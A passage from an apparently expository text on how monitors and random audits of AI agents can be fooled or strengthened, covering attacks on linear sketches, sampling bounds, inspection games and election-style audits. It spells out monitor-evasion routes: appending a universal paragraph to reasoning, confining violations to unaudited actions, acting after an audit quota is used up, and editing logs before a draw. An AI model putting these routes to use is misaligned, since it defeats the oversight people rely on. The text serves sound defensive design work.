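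A monitor that always reads the end of the reasoning seems more vulnerable to a universal addition. Li and colleagues found that models often keep writing after they have reached an answer, and that replacing this extra text hardly affects accuracy. A model could probably end any chain of thought with the same harmless paragraph and still give the answer it had already reached.

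## Fixed numerical summaries and adaptive search

A monitor that always reads only the end of a record misses everything earlier. A numerical summary can use all of the evidence and still lose most of the information in it, because it combines many numbers into a few.

Suppose an internet provider counts the traffic from each of a million addresses and wants to know when a few addresses dominate. One useful measure is the Euclidean norm of the list of counts, the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm is 50 if four addresses send 25 units each, and 100 if one address sends all 100 units. Below, the "size" of a list means its Euclidean norm.

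A linear sketch reduces a list of *n* numbers to *k* fixed weighted sums, where *k* is much smaller than *n*. In matrix notation, it replaces the list **v** with **Av**, where **A** holds the weights. A program then estimates the size of the list from the sums alone. When one number in the list changes, the program only has to add the change, multiplied by that number's weight in each sum, to the existing sums. Two offices can add their sketches to get a sketch of their combined traffic if both use the same weights.

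*The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) describes a simple sketch called AMS, after its inventors Alon, Matias and Szegedy. It gives each entry in a list a random sign, adds up the signed entries and squares the total. For the list (3, 4), the result is 49 if the signs agree and 1 if they differ. The average is 25, which is the correct squared size, 3² + 4². A single result is a poor estimate, but combining *k* of them reduces the typical error to about 1/√*k*.

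### A direction that the sums cannot detect

The smallest useful example has three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and two sums, *x* + *y* and *y* + *z*. Adding (1, −1, 1) to (*x*, *y*, *z*) changes the first sum by 1 − 1 = 0 and the second by −1 + 1 = 0. Adding (10, −10, 10) also leaves both sums unchanged.

| List | *x* + *y* | *y* + *z* | True size |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | 5 | 4 | 3.7 |
| (12, −7, 11) | 5 | 4 | 17.7 |

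A monitor that should flag lists with a size above 10 cannot judge both of these lists correctly, by the proof about identical views. Adding the same direction to any list leaves its sums unchanged, so the direction is a universal addition. Every linear sketch that reduces *n* entries to *k* sums, with *k* < *n*, has at least *n* − *k* independent directions of this kind.

Changing a list along a hidden direction leaves the monitor's sums the same, so it cannot change the verdict, whereas adding good words to spam can get it past a filter. Someone can start from a list that the monitor accepts and use a hidden direction to make some of its numbers as large as they like, and the monitor will still accept it.

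### Learning the weights from the answers

Anyone who knows the weights can find a hidden direction with ordinary algebra. Someone who doesn't could try lists at random, but this is impractical for a good sketch. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) explain in *The Cost of Compression* that every fixed sketch fails on some lists, but that finding such a list without using the answers takes a number of attempts exponential in *k*.

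Adaptive search, in which the outsider chooses each new input based on earlier answers, is much faster. Suppose an AMS sketch keeps a single sum, and the outsider starts with a list that has a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The outsider changes each of the next 99 entries to 1 in turn, keeping the change only if the estimated size goes up. The estimate goes up only when the sketch gives that entry the same sign as the first, so the list ends up with about 50 ones, all with the same sign. Its true size is then about √50, or 7, but the estimate is about 50.

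If a sketch uses the standard formula, adding more sums makes it only slightly harder to mislead. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (2020) gives an attack on AMS in which the number of updates required is roughly proportional to the size of the sketch.

Inputs can depend on earlier answers even when nobody intends an attack. *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?* (Hardt and Woodruff, 2012) gives the example of a grocery store that uses a sketch to estimate its best-selling items. The store changes its stock based on the estimates, which affects the sales the sketch summarizes next.

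### From particular formulas to every linear sketch

Hardt and Woodruff proved that an attacker can defeat any linear sketch, even if the defender replaces the standard formula with one that reveals less. In their proof, the responder (the program that answers from the sums) has the easy task of answering "small" for lists with a size of at most 1 and "large" for lists with a size of at least *B*. Either answer is acceptable in between. An attacker who sees only these answers can force frequent errors with a number of queries that grows as a fixed power of *k* and *B*.

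The attacker submits random lists and keeps those that the responder calls large. Lists that happen to line up with the directions the sketch measures produce larger sums, so the responder is slightly more likely to call them large. The attacker combines many of the kept lists to find a direction that lies almost entirely among the measured ones, then repeats the process with lists nearly perpendicular to that direction.

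Each round removes one measured direction. In the three-number example, the measured directions are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), and only multiples of (1, −1, 1) are perpendicular to both. In a larger sketch, the attacker stops when only a few measured directions are left, because the sums then contain too little information for reliable answers. The proof covers sketches with almost as many sums as the list has entries, so adding sums up to that number does not prevent the attack.

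The number of queries in this result grew as a high power of *k*, while the best defenses were known to survive only about *k*² queries. Later work closed the gap in stages. In *Tricking the Hashing Trick*, Cohen, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found an attack with about *k*² queries on AMS and on CountSketch, a related sketch that also identifies the largest entries. Ahmadian and colleagues extended the *k*² bound to every linear sketch but could not guarantee that the responder itself would fail. Cohen and Stemmer (October 2026) removed that limitation in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*.

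The table compares the attacks at a fixed level of accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Attack | Sketches covered | Queries | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* | AMS | *k* | The standard formula fails |
| Hardt and Woodruff | All linear sketches | A higher power of *k* | Frequent errors by any responder that keeps one rule throughout each round |
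| Cohen and colleagues | AMS and CountSketch | *k*² | An input on which the usual formulas fail |
| Ahmadian and colleagues | All linear sketches of long enough lists | *k*² | Either frequent errors, or an input that defeats the best formula for the attack's own queries |
| Cohen and Stemmer | All linear sketches with *n* > 40*k* | *k*² | Errors by any responder on nearly half the queries in some round |

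Cohen and Stemmer allow the responder unlimited computation. It has access to the weights, the attack method, the full history and the distribution from which the attacker will draw the next list. It can also change its rule after every query. It lacks only the current list itself, which it receives as sums. With probability at least 0.9, the attack still produces a round in which the share of wrong answers is as close to half as the attacker chose in advance. When there are two possible answers, no attack could guarantee more than half, because a responder could choose each answer by tossing a coin.

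Doubling the number of sums therefore gives a defender only about four times as many safe queries. The theorem doesn't give the number of queries that would break a particular sketch, because Cohen and Stemmer did not try to make the constants small.

### Why about *k*² queries are enough

Each list in the attack has a signal in one entry and random noise in many others. In the three-number example, suppose *x* holds the signal and *y* and *z* hold the noise. The list (1, 0, 0), which is all signal, and the list (0, 1, −1), which is all noise, both give the sums 1 and 0. The lists differ by (1, −1, 1), the hidden direction. The attack searches for noise that gives the same sums as the signal.

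The noise has nearly the same total size in every list, so a list's size depends almost entirely on its signal. To answer accurately, the responder must in effect estimate the signal from the sums, and the noise raises or lowers this estimate. When the signal is near the boundary between "small" and "large", noise that raises the estimate makes the answer "large" more likely. Accurate answers therefore contain a little information about which noise changes the estimate the way signal does.

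The attacker adds up the noise from lists that the responder called large and subtracts the noise from the others. At constant accuracy and ignoring logarithms, the analysis by Ahmadian and colleagues gives the following growth after *r* queries:

- the combined noise shifts the best estimate of the signal by about *r*/*k*;
- the length of the combined noise is only about √*r*, because its random parts mostly cancel.

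Scaled down to length 1, the combined noise shifts the estimate by about (*r*/*k*)/√*r* = √*r*/*k*. This becomes substantial when *r* is about *k*².

Cohen and Stemmer's attack repeats the process in rounds of roughly *k* queries. After each round, the attacker shifts more of the noise into the direction just found, keeping the total noise fixed. This makes it harder to use the sums to distinguish lists with small signals from lists with large ones. If too many answers in a round are wrong, the attack stops and returns that round.

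A responder can try to mislead the attacker by letting its answers depend on irrelevant features of the sums. To account for this, the proof tracks the relative entropy between the current noise pattern and one that would defeat any responder. The attacker doesn't know that pattern, but the proof only requires that it exists. The relative entropy starts below a known limit and can't be negative, and accurate rounds reduce it overall. So at constant accuracy, the responder fails within about *k* log *k* rounds, or about *k*² log *k* queries in total.

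More accurate answers reveal more. If α is the relative error allowed, the attack needs on the order of

*k* + α²*k*² log(2 + α²*k*)

queries. Halving the allowed error cuts the second term to about a quarter. When α is close to 1/√*k*, about the best accuracy that *k* sums can give, a number of queries proportional to *k* is enough.

Ahmadian and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they ran a simplified attack on sketches with 100 to 1,000 sums. Responders that added noise to their answers were less accurate at first, but their errors grew more slowly. The attack worked on lists only two to five times as long as the sketch, although the theory required far longer ones. However, all the queries in the simplified attack had a size close to √2, so a responder that always answered √2 would have been right every time and revealed nothing. The full attack prevents this by varying the signal.

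### One method, different inputs

The method is "universal" in that the same procedure works on every linear sketch, though it finds different lists for each one. If the second sum in the small example were *y* − *z* instead of *y* + *z*, the hidden direction would be (1, −1, −1), and adding the old direction, (1, −1, 1), would change the second sum by −2. A hidden direction can therefore be added to any input to one sketch without changing its sums, but it may change the sums of a sketch with other weights. Concluding from these theorems that one list defeats every sketch would repeat the quantifier shift from the three-check example.

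The attack also returns a distribution of hard inputs instead of a single list, because a responder could memorize the right answer for one list. Hardt and Woodruff illustrate this with a random choice between a list of zeros and a list that lies along a hidden direction. Both give sums of zero, so no rule can reliably tell whether the list's size is zero or large. Cohen and Stemmer call a distribution universally hard if every rule has at least some fixed error rate on it, even one designed with full knowledge of the weights and the distribution. Their attack is designed to produce such a distribution but may stop earlier if the responder makes enough mistakes on an easier one.

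### Defenses that use noise and fresh randomness

The simplest defense is to keep many independent sketches and use each for only one answer, so 10,000 answers need 10,000 sketches. An attacker then learns about weights that the program will never use again.

*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) reduces this number to about its square root, or roughly 100 sketches before logarithmic factors. Its program uses all the sketches and returns a noisy median of their estimates. The noise ensures that replacing the random weights of any one sketch would barely change the probability of any answer. This property, called differential privacy, usually protects people's records in a database, but here it protects the sketches' random weights.

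Blanc (2023) shows in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* that random selection can supply the noise. If the program computes each answer from a fresh random subsample of its data and outputs only a few bits, the answers stay representative even when the questions are adaptive. When applied to sketches, both defenses work for about *k*² queries at constant accuracy. Cohen and Stemmer's attack succeeds after about the same number, so a better formula can't protect a fixed linear sketch for many more queries.

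At higher accuracy, the older defenses guarantee only about α⁴*k*² queries, fewer than the attack needs. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) closed this gap for sketches with about 1/α² sums, where the older guarantee covers hardly more than one query. Its responder, which remembers earlier queries, withstands about 1/α² queries, as many as the attack needs up to logarithmic factors.

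A defender can get past the quadratic limit by changing the sketch during use. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts new sketches with fresh weights while the data are still arriving. A new sketch has no record of the earlier data, so the program combines it with an old one. If the earlier and later data are nearly perpendicular, the program can add their squared sizes. Otherwise, it uses the old sketch to find the error in that sum, and it learns about the earlier data from the correction, so it rarely has to use the old sketch's weights.

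This method stays accurate through a number of adaptive updates polynomial in *n*, and its memory grows only as a power of log *n*. Researchers had widely conjectured that this task required memory proportional to *n*. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and Woodruff, 2026) extends the result to other measures, including the number of distinct items. Limited memory therefore doesn't rule out accuracy under adaptive updates, but the program has to follow one continuous stream and doesn't produce a common fixed sketch that separate offices could compute and combine.

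Limiting how often each item appears in the queries also helps. Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025), in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier*, studied sketches that count distinct items. Their method can answer exponentially many adaptive queries if no item appears in more than about *k*² of them. In simulations, tracking how many queries each item appeared in increased the number of queries the sketch could support by a factor of 12 to 100.

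### How far the result extends

The theorem covers only linear summaries used to estimate Euclidean size, and it assumes that the attacker can choose the numbers in the list freely. If all inputs use the same *k* known entries, a suitable sketch can recover those entries exactly, and the attacker learns nothing about the weights from its answers. The theorem doesn't directly apply to linear probes on a language model's activations, because attackers cannot set the activations freely.

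The attacker must also see whether each answer is "small" or "large", so a monitor that hides its scores still helps the attacker if it shows whether it accepted each input. Training can exploit the same kind of feedback, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' failed run. However, their grader was not a linear sketch, so the *k*² bound cannot be used to estimate how quickly training would find an empty response that passes.

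Cohen and Stemmer cautiously extend the lesson to machine learning, using a model in which a fixed linear layer compresses the input and developers repeatedly retrain only the later layers. As an idealized version, they study responders whose answers depend on the sums only through the best available estimate of the signal. These responders are somewhat easier to attack because the logarithmic factor disappears. Rounding the answers or adding noise doesn't prevent the attack. Retraining the later layers cannot restore information that the fixed layer has discarded. Cohen and Stemmer suggest studying defenses that periodically replace the compressing layer.

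They do not establish when a trained network is close enough to this idealized responder, or whether similar attacks work on nonlinear summaries. Ahmadian and colleagues raise a related question about image classifiers, whose early layers are often largely linear. Attacks on these classifiers also combine small random changes that push the output in the same direction, so the same mechanism may explain part of their weakness.

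## Random audits of actions

In a random audit, a reviewer reads a few actions in full, with a new random selection each time. A linear sketch uses every number in a list but always combines them with the same weights, which an attacker can gradually learn. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and the reviewer has time to read 100, the chance of finding a violation depends mostly on how many violations there are.

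### The chance of finding a violation

Let *N* be the number of actions, *m* the number the reviewer reads and *b* the number of violations. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are C(*N*, *m*) possible samples, all equally likely, and C(*N* − *b*, *m*) of them contain only clean actions. The chance that the sample contains at least one violation is therefore

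1 − C(*N* − *b*, *m*) / C(*N*, *m*).

For a single violation, this is *m*/*N*. When both *b* and *m* are small compared with *N*, the sample misses each violation almost independently, so the formula is close to 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)ᵇ.

| Violations among 10,000 actions | 100 actions read | 1,000 actions read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65% |
| 100 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

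To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of ten violations, the reviewer must read nearly 2,600 actions. If there is only one violation, the reviewer must read 9,500.

If violations make up a fixed share of the record, its length hardly affects the chance that a random sample of a given size includes one. When 1% of actions are violations, reading 100 at random finds at least one a little over 63% of the time, whether the agent took 10,000 actions or 10 million. Small samples therefore work well for detecting common problems, even in very large records.

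These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every violation in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only half, the chance of catching a single violation falls to 0.5%, and the chance of catching at least one of 100 falls from 64% to about 40%. Reviewers can do much worse than that. In Anthropic's study, most of the testers approved a dangerous command that was on their screen.

The same audit that nearly always misses an isolated violation will usually catch an agent that commits violations regularly. If an agent commits one violation every day and faces a new draw each day, the chance that at least one violation has been sampled passes 50% on day 69 and reaches about 97% after a year.

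### No sampling rule does better against one violation

If the agent knows how the reviewer chooses which actions to read, a reviewer who reads *m* of *N* actions cannot guarantee more than an *m*/*N* chance of catching a single violation. To prove this, let *pᵢ* be the probability that the reviewer reads action *i* when the whole record is clean. These probabilities add up to *m*, so their average is *m*/*N*. At least one action must have a probability no higher than this average, and the agent can put its violation there.

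The proof also covers a reviewer who chooses what to read next based on what they have read so far, but only if the violation leaves no sign in the other actions. Until they reach the violation, this reviewer makes the same choices as on a clean record, so they reach action *i* with the same probability *pᵢ*. A uniform random sample includes every action with probability exactly *m*/*N*, so it gives the best possible guarantee.

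Each possible sample is a separate check, and a record with one violation passes 99% of them. Such a record is therefore a universal input over the possible samples. Creating one takes no skill, because under uniform sampling the violation can be anywhere in the record. Even a record with 68 violations passes slightly more than half of the samples. A master print or a jailbreak suffix exploits the way a particular monitor judges its input, so a better matcher or more training may help. In a random audit, the reviewer can judge every sampled action correctly and still miss a violation that was not in the sample.

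A defender can catch more violations by making each one show up in more places. If copying a customer list leaves traces in 100 of 10,000 actions, a random sample of 100 actions finds at least one trace 64% of the time. Some proof systems encode records so that any error spreads widely. A defender can also shorten the list of actions that need checking. If only 200 of the 10,000 actions could have sent data outside the company, reading 100 of those catches a single leak half the time. The limit still applies, with *N* equal to 200, and the improvement depends on knowing where a leak can occur.

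### When an audit deters

An audit that would usually miss a violation can still deter it if the penalty for getting caught is severe enough. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources chooses what to check, and the inspected party chooses whether to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the mathematical study of this problem to arms control work in the 1960s.

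Suppose a violation gains the violator *g* if it goes undetected and costs the violator *L* if it is detected, compared with obeying the rules. If the probability of detection is *q*, the expected result of a violation is

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qL*.

This is negative when *q* > *g*/(*g* + *L*). Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition for a state deciding whether to keep a disarmament treaty.

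For example, if the gain is 10 and the loss is 490, the threshold is 10/500, or 2%. A reviewer who reads 100 of 10,000 actions detects a single violation 1% of the time, so the violator's expected result is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 490 = 5. It becomes negative if the reviewer reads more than 200 actions. But if the gain is 1,000 and the loss is still 490, the threshold is 67%, and the reviewer must read more than 6,700 actions. Random audits are therefore weakest against a single act that is very valuable to the violator.

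Avenhaus applies the theory to ticket inspections on public transport in Munich. A passenger who dodges a fare *f* and gets caught pays a fine *b*, so dodging saves money on average if the chance of inspection is below *f*/*b*. This is the same threshold as before, with *g* = *f* and *L* = *b* − *f*. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, the threshold is 5%. The actual figures for Munich roughly matched this rule. According to the model, fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half.

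One explanation Avenhaus offers is that the inspections were not purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they reached them. Another is that the inspectors did not take enough account of differences in how often and when passengers travel. Work on arms control suggests inspecting most heavily where violations are most profitable, though violations will then concentrate there too.

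False alarms weaken deterrence because they also punish people who obey the rules. If an honest party faces a false accusation with probability α and loses *F* each time, the threshold rises to (*g* + α*F*)/(*g* + *L*). In the example with a threshold of 2%, a 5% chance of losing 100 to a false accusation raises the threshold to 3%.

If everyone obeys, inspections only use up resources and raise false alarms, so the inspector is tempted to stop, which makes violations worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can escape this cycle by credibly announcing in advance how intensively it will inspect, without revealing which objects it will check, and then keeping to that policy.

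### What a loss means for an AI system

For a fare dodger, *L* is money. For an AI system, its meaning depends on whether the system is still being trained.

During training, *L* can be a penalty that changes the model's weights. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offense against the chance and severity of punishment. The paper uses "incentivized" only to mean that training makes a behavior more likely, so the model doesn't have to know about the penalty or fear it.

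The threshold is then the point at which the average reward for a violation falls below the reward for behaving well. But with an audit rate of 1%, training rewards the violation about 99 times for each time it penalizes it, so the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. A short run might contain no penalties. And if audited situations look different from unaudited ones, training may teach the model to behave well only in situations that look audited.

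After deployment, finding a violation usually doesn't change the model immediately. The developer may retrain it, restrict its access or withdraw it, but these consequences deter the model only if it anticipates them and acts to avoid them, so we can't simply assume a value for *L*. The audit may still deter the company that runs the model, which can lose money or customers. It can also lead someone to repair the damage, if repair is possible.

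A larger penalty may also reduce auditing. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, itself a model trained on rewards for catching bad answers. At equilibrium, neither gains by changing its behavior. The audit rate is then the solver's extra reward for misbehaving divided by the difference between its rewards for a good answer and for a bad one that gets caught, so doubling that difference halves the audit rate.

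The solver's rate of good behavior at this equilibrium is

(*c* − *a*) / (*c* + *f*),

where *c* is the auditor's reward for a catch, *a* is the cost of an audit and *f* is the additional cost of auditing a good answer. If these are 10, 1 and 2, the solver behaves well 75% of the time. The solver's own penalty doesn't appear in the formula. A harsher penalty makes the auditor relax until misbehavior is as common as before, so to improve the solver's behavior, the designer must change the auditor's rewards.

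This equilibrium isn't stable in general, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust both models' rewards during training. Their method reduced hallucinations (confident but wrong answers) on programming tests by up to 52% with the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A company can also avoid the problem by fixing its audit rate in advance, so that its reviewers keep reading even when they find nothing.

### Many agents and one audit budget

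The threshold becomes harder to meet when many agents share the same auditors. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who may exaggerate a claim to get a larger payment. Their motivating example is a US benefit program with a $2,000 limit on assets, where the agency can check only some applicants.

In their worked example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit always exposes a false claim, and the penalty is 4. An applicant who qualifies for 1 but claims 2 expects 2 − 4*p*, where *p* is the share of high claims that the agency audits. This is more than the honest payment of 1 if *p* is below 1/4, so everyone claims the high payment below that rate and tells the truth above it.

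Just above the threshold audit rate of 1/4, the agency's value is almost 1.875 per applicant. At exactly 1/4, applicants are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, and in the worst case they all lie, which reduces the value to 0.25. No rate is optimal, because the agency can always save a little by lowering the rate closer to 1/4, but it loses most of the value if the rate reaches 1/4.

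A fixed audit budget adds another danger, because the share of claims audited falls as more people lie. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and the agency has a budget for 200 audits. If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims, the agency audits 40% of them, and lying is unprofitable. If everyone claims the high payment, the agency audits only 20% of the claims, and lying is profitable. Both situations sustain themselves. Das and colleagues prove that universal lying remains an equilibrium under every audit policy until the budget exceeds a threshold, here 250 audits. More than 125 would be enough to deter each applicant if the agency could count on all the others to be honest.

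A company with a fixed number of reviewers could face the same problem if its agents respond to the risk of an audit. A surge in risky actions spreads the reviews more thinly, so each violation is less likely to be caught. In Das and colleagues' model, doubling the penalty lets the agency halve its audit rate without changing anyone's choices. The agency gains nothing by letting the audit rate depend on the overall pattern of claims when it pays for each audit and penalties grow proportionally no faster than payments.

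### Fixing the record before the draw

The detection formula assumes that the agent can't tell which actions the reviewer will read. An agent that knows the sample can behave well on those 100 actions and confine its violations to the other 9,900. The chance of detection is then zero, however many violations there are.

Keeping the selection secret until the agent acts is not enough if the agent can still edit the record, because it could then remove evidence from the 100 entries the reviewer drew. Someone must lock the record after the agent acts and before the reviewer draws the entries. A company can do this by copying each entry to storage that the agent can't change. It can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the record that would almost certainly change if anyone altered an entry.

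The company being audited must also be unable to redraw the sample. A record with 100 violations passes on a single random sample about 36% of the time. If the company could secretly draw ten samples and present the best one, the record would pass about 99% of the time.

In *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated how keeping an audit schedule secret affects detection. A company reports a figure in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor checks four rounds chosen at random. If the company knows the schedule, it can report honestly in those four rounds and add 5 percentage points in the other eight. The auditor never caught this in 30 runs. When the schedule was secret and the company inflated every report, the auditor caught it in all 30, after an average of 1.3 rounds.

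A company that guessed four rounds and was honest only in those was also caught every time, after an average of 2.1 rounds. A guess has only a 1 in 495 chance of matching all four audited rounds. The number of audits was the same throughout, so the difference in results came entirely from keeping the audited rounds secret. The simulated companies follow fixed strategies and have no costs or profits, so the results don't predict how a real company would behave.

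The simulation also shows why the auditor should control how much evidence the record contains. The auditor tolerates differences that chance could explain, and these are larger when a report is based on fewer cases. For a reported figure near 50%, the tolerance is about 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 with 100. A company that bases its report on 100 cases can therefore exaggerate by 5 points and pass an audit in every round. Requiring at least 500 cases exposed the exaggeration at the first audit, although the rule would also flag honest reports about small groups. An agent that chose how much detail to log could exploit the same tolerance.

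According to *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026), the random draw that decides whether an action is audited must not affect anything the agent sees before it commits to that action. Otherwise, an estimate of the agent's violation rate based on audited actions can be too low by as much as (1 − ε)*D*, where ε is the audit rate and *D* is the total variation distance between what the agent sees when it will be audited and what it sees when it will not.

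### Samples that an adversary can watch

An agent may learn which of its past actions were audited, for example because a reviewer asks about one, even if it can't predict which will be audited next. Whether this helps the agent depends on how the reviewer chooses the sample.

An exact daily quota makes random audits easier to evade. Suppose the reviewer must read exactly 100 of the day's 10,000 actions, chosen at random, and reads each one as it occurs. An agent that counts the reviews knows after the hundredth that nobody will read the rest, so it can wait until then to misbehave. The 100 reviews divide the 9,900 unread actions into 101 stretches of equal average length, so on average about 98 actions remain after the last review.

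The reviewer can avoid this by making a separate random choice for each action, with a 1% chance of reading it. The number of reviews then varies from day to day, usually between 80 and 120, but past choices don't help anyone predict future ones. Statisticians call this Bernoulli sampling.

Even so, an adversary who sees which items are sampled can sometimes make the sample misleading. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies an adversary who submits items one at a time, sees after each whether the sampler kept it, and tries to make the sample unrepresentative of the whole stream.

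Their attack uses numbers between 0 and 1. The adversary first submits 0.5. If the sampler keeps it, all later numbers will be higher; otherwise, they will be lower. The adversary then submits the midpoint of the remaining range and continues in the same way.

| Number submitted | Kept? | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| 0.75 | no | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 0.625 | no | 0.5 to 0.625 |
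| 0.5625 | yes | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 0.59375 | no | 0.5625 to 0.59375 |

Every new number is higher than all those the sampler has kept and lower than all those it has skipped. The sample therefore always consists of the smallest numbers in the stream, here 0.5 and 0.5625. If the numbers were payments by an agent, a reviewer who estimated the typical payment from the sample would get a figure that was far too low. As Woodruff and Zhou explain, the usual guarantees for sampling require the data to be independent of the draw, but the adversary has made the data depend on it.

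The attack works almost as well on reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of items, *k*. The first *k* items go into the sample, and each later item *i* replaces a random item in the sample with probability *k*/*i*. Under the attack, the final sample probably comes entirely from roughly the *k* ln *n* smallest of the *n* numbers.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that a larger sample restores the guarantee. Suppose the reviewer cares about a list of categories, such as "payments up to $50" and "payments up to $60", and wants each category's share of the sample to be within ε of its share of the stream. If there are *R* categories, a reservoir sample achieves this for all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the adversary does, when

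*k* ≥ 2[ln *R* + ln(2/δ)] / ε².

The table gives the sample size for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% probability.

| Number of categories | Sample size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,952 |
| 1,000 | 8,478 |
| 1,000,000 | 14,004 |

For a single category chosen in advance, watching the sample gives the adversary almost no advantage. The adversary decides whether the next item belongs to the category, but whether that item is sampled doesn't depend on the decision. With Bernoulli sampling, each item therefore changes the suitably scaled difference between the sample and the stream by zero on average, whatever has been sampled so far.

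With many categories, the adversary can influence which one the sample gets wrong. In the example above, the misleading category is "numbers up to 0.5625", which covers the whole sample but only two fifths of the stream. Nobody could have named this category before the draw. The theorem accounts for this by making the probability of an error in any one category so small that the sum over all *R* categories is at most δ. Dogariu and Yu give a short version of the proof in *Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning* (2023).

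If no adversary watches the sampling, the necessary sample size depends on the categories' VC dimension instead of their number. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of items that the categories can divide in every possible way. For categories of the form "up to *s*", it is 1, however many values *s* can take. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that when the adversary watches, the sample must grow to some extent with the number of categories, because an improved attack succeeds if the sample is smaller than a constant times ln *R* / ln *n*.

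*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) uses another measure, the Littlestone dimension. This is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers matches some category. The attack follows one of these paths, with "kept" and "not kept" as the answers.

The attack needs extremely precise numbers. Halving the range 10,000 times takes numbers with about 3,000 decimal digits. In the improved version, the adversary submits a number near the top of the range, because the sampler will probably pass over it and the range will then shrink only slightly. At a sampling rate of 1%, the numbers still need about 240 digits. An agent that can make payments of up to $1 million in whole cents has only 100 million amounts to choose from and would run out of them after a little more than 300 payments. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev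 conclude that random sampling is largely safe in practice if the sample is big enough.

Their guarantee limits the error in estimated shares, however, and doesn't help with rare violations. If one action in 10,000 is a violation and the sample contains none, the estimate of zero is off by only 0.01 percentage points, well within the permitted error. The limit of *m*/*N* still applies.

### Risk-limiting election audits

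Election officials use random samples to check whether vote-counting machines identified the right winner. A risk-limiting audit caps the chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected. With a risk limit of 10%, the audit corrects a wrong outcome at least 90% of the time.

Before the audit, voters mark or verify paper ballots, officials store them, and the machines produce a result. Officials draw the sample only after the initial result is public, because anyone who knew the sample earlier could safely tamper with the other ballots. Several people each contribute digits to the starting number for the draw so that none of them can control it, and the public can watch. Officials should then examine the chosen ballots immediately, since a delay would give an insider time to alter them to match false computer records.

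The size of the sample depends on the margin of victory. In a contest with 64,000 ballots, a margin of 8% is 5,120 votes. Moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so at least 2,560 ballots, or 4% of the total, must have been miscounted for the wrong candidate to have won. By the detection formula, 57 random ballots have a 90% chance of including at least one of them. In practice, an audit that compares paper ballots with the machine's record of each needs about 80 ballots, because the auditors must also judge whether the discrepancies they find could add up to a wrong winner.

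| Ballots cast | Margin | Wrong ballots needed to change the winner | Sample with a 90% chance of including one | Sample in an actual audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 8% | 2,560 | 57 | 80 |
| 4,000 | 2% | 40 | 223 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 2,735 | 3,000 |

In the closest contest, two wrong ballots could change the result, so officials must examine three quarters of the ballots. The size of the electorate matters much less, since the contest with 64,000 ballots needs the smallest sample. If the sample doesn't confirm the result, officials draw more ballots, up to a full hand count if necessary.

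Less detailed records require larger samples. If officials can't match each paper ballot to a machine record, they must estimate the vote shares from the sample alone, which takes about 700 ballots in the 64,000-ballot contest. If they can compare only the totals for batches of 500, they must count about 13,000 ballots, because the wrong ballots could all be in a few batches.

All of this depends on the paper ballots being trustworthy. Maryland has compared machine records with ballot images made by the same machines, so a single fault could corrupt both. Some Florida counties instead copy the paper ballots on independent machines the next day. An agent that writes its own log has the same problem as Maryland's audit, because every entry a reviewer samples may agree with a false log.

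Election audits can use small samples because many ballots must be miscounted before the result is wrong. Some claims about AI agents have a similar margin. Suppose a company claims that at least 95% of an agent's 10,000 refunds were correct, and it has marked 99% as correct. The claim is false only if more than 400 of the refunds marked correct were wrong. In that case, reading 57 of them at random would find a wrong one about 90% of the time. The claim that the agent never copied the customer list has no margin, because a single action would make it false. An auditor would have to read 9,000 of 10,000 actions to have a 90% chance of catching that one.

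## Records encoded so that a few random checks suffice

A random audit usually misses a lone violation because the reviewer reads only a few places in the record. For some records, the writer can prevent this by encoding the record so that each part affects most of the encoded version. Hiding or altering one part then disturbs most of the encoded version, so a bad record passes only a tiny share of the possible checks. The reviewer still reads only part of the record, but a few random checks will almost certainly find the disturbance.

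### Erasure coding with a polynomial

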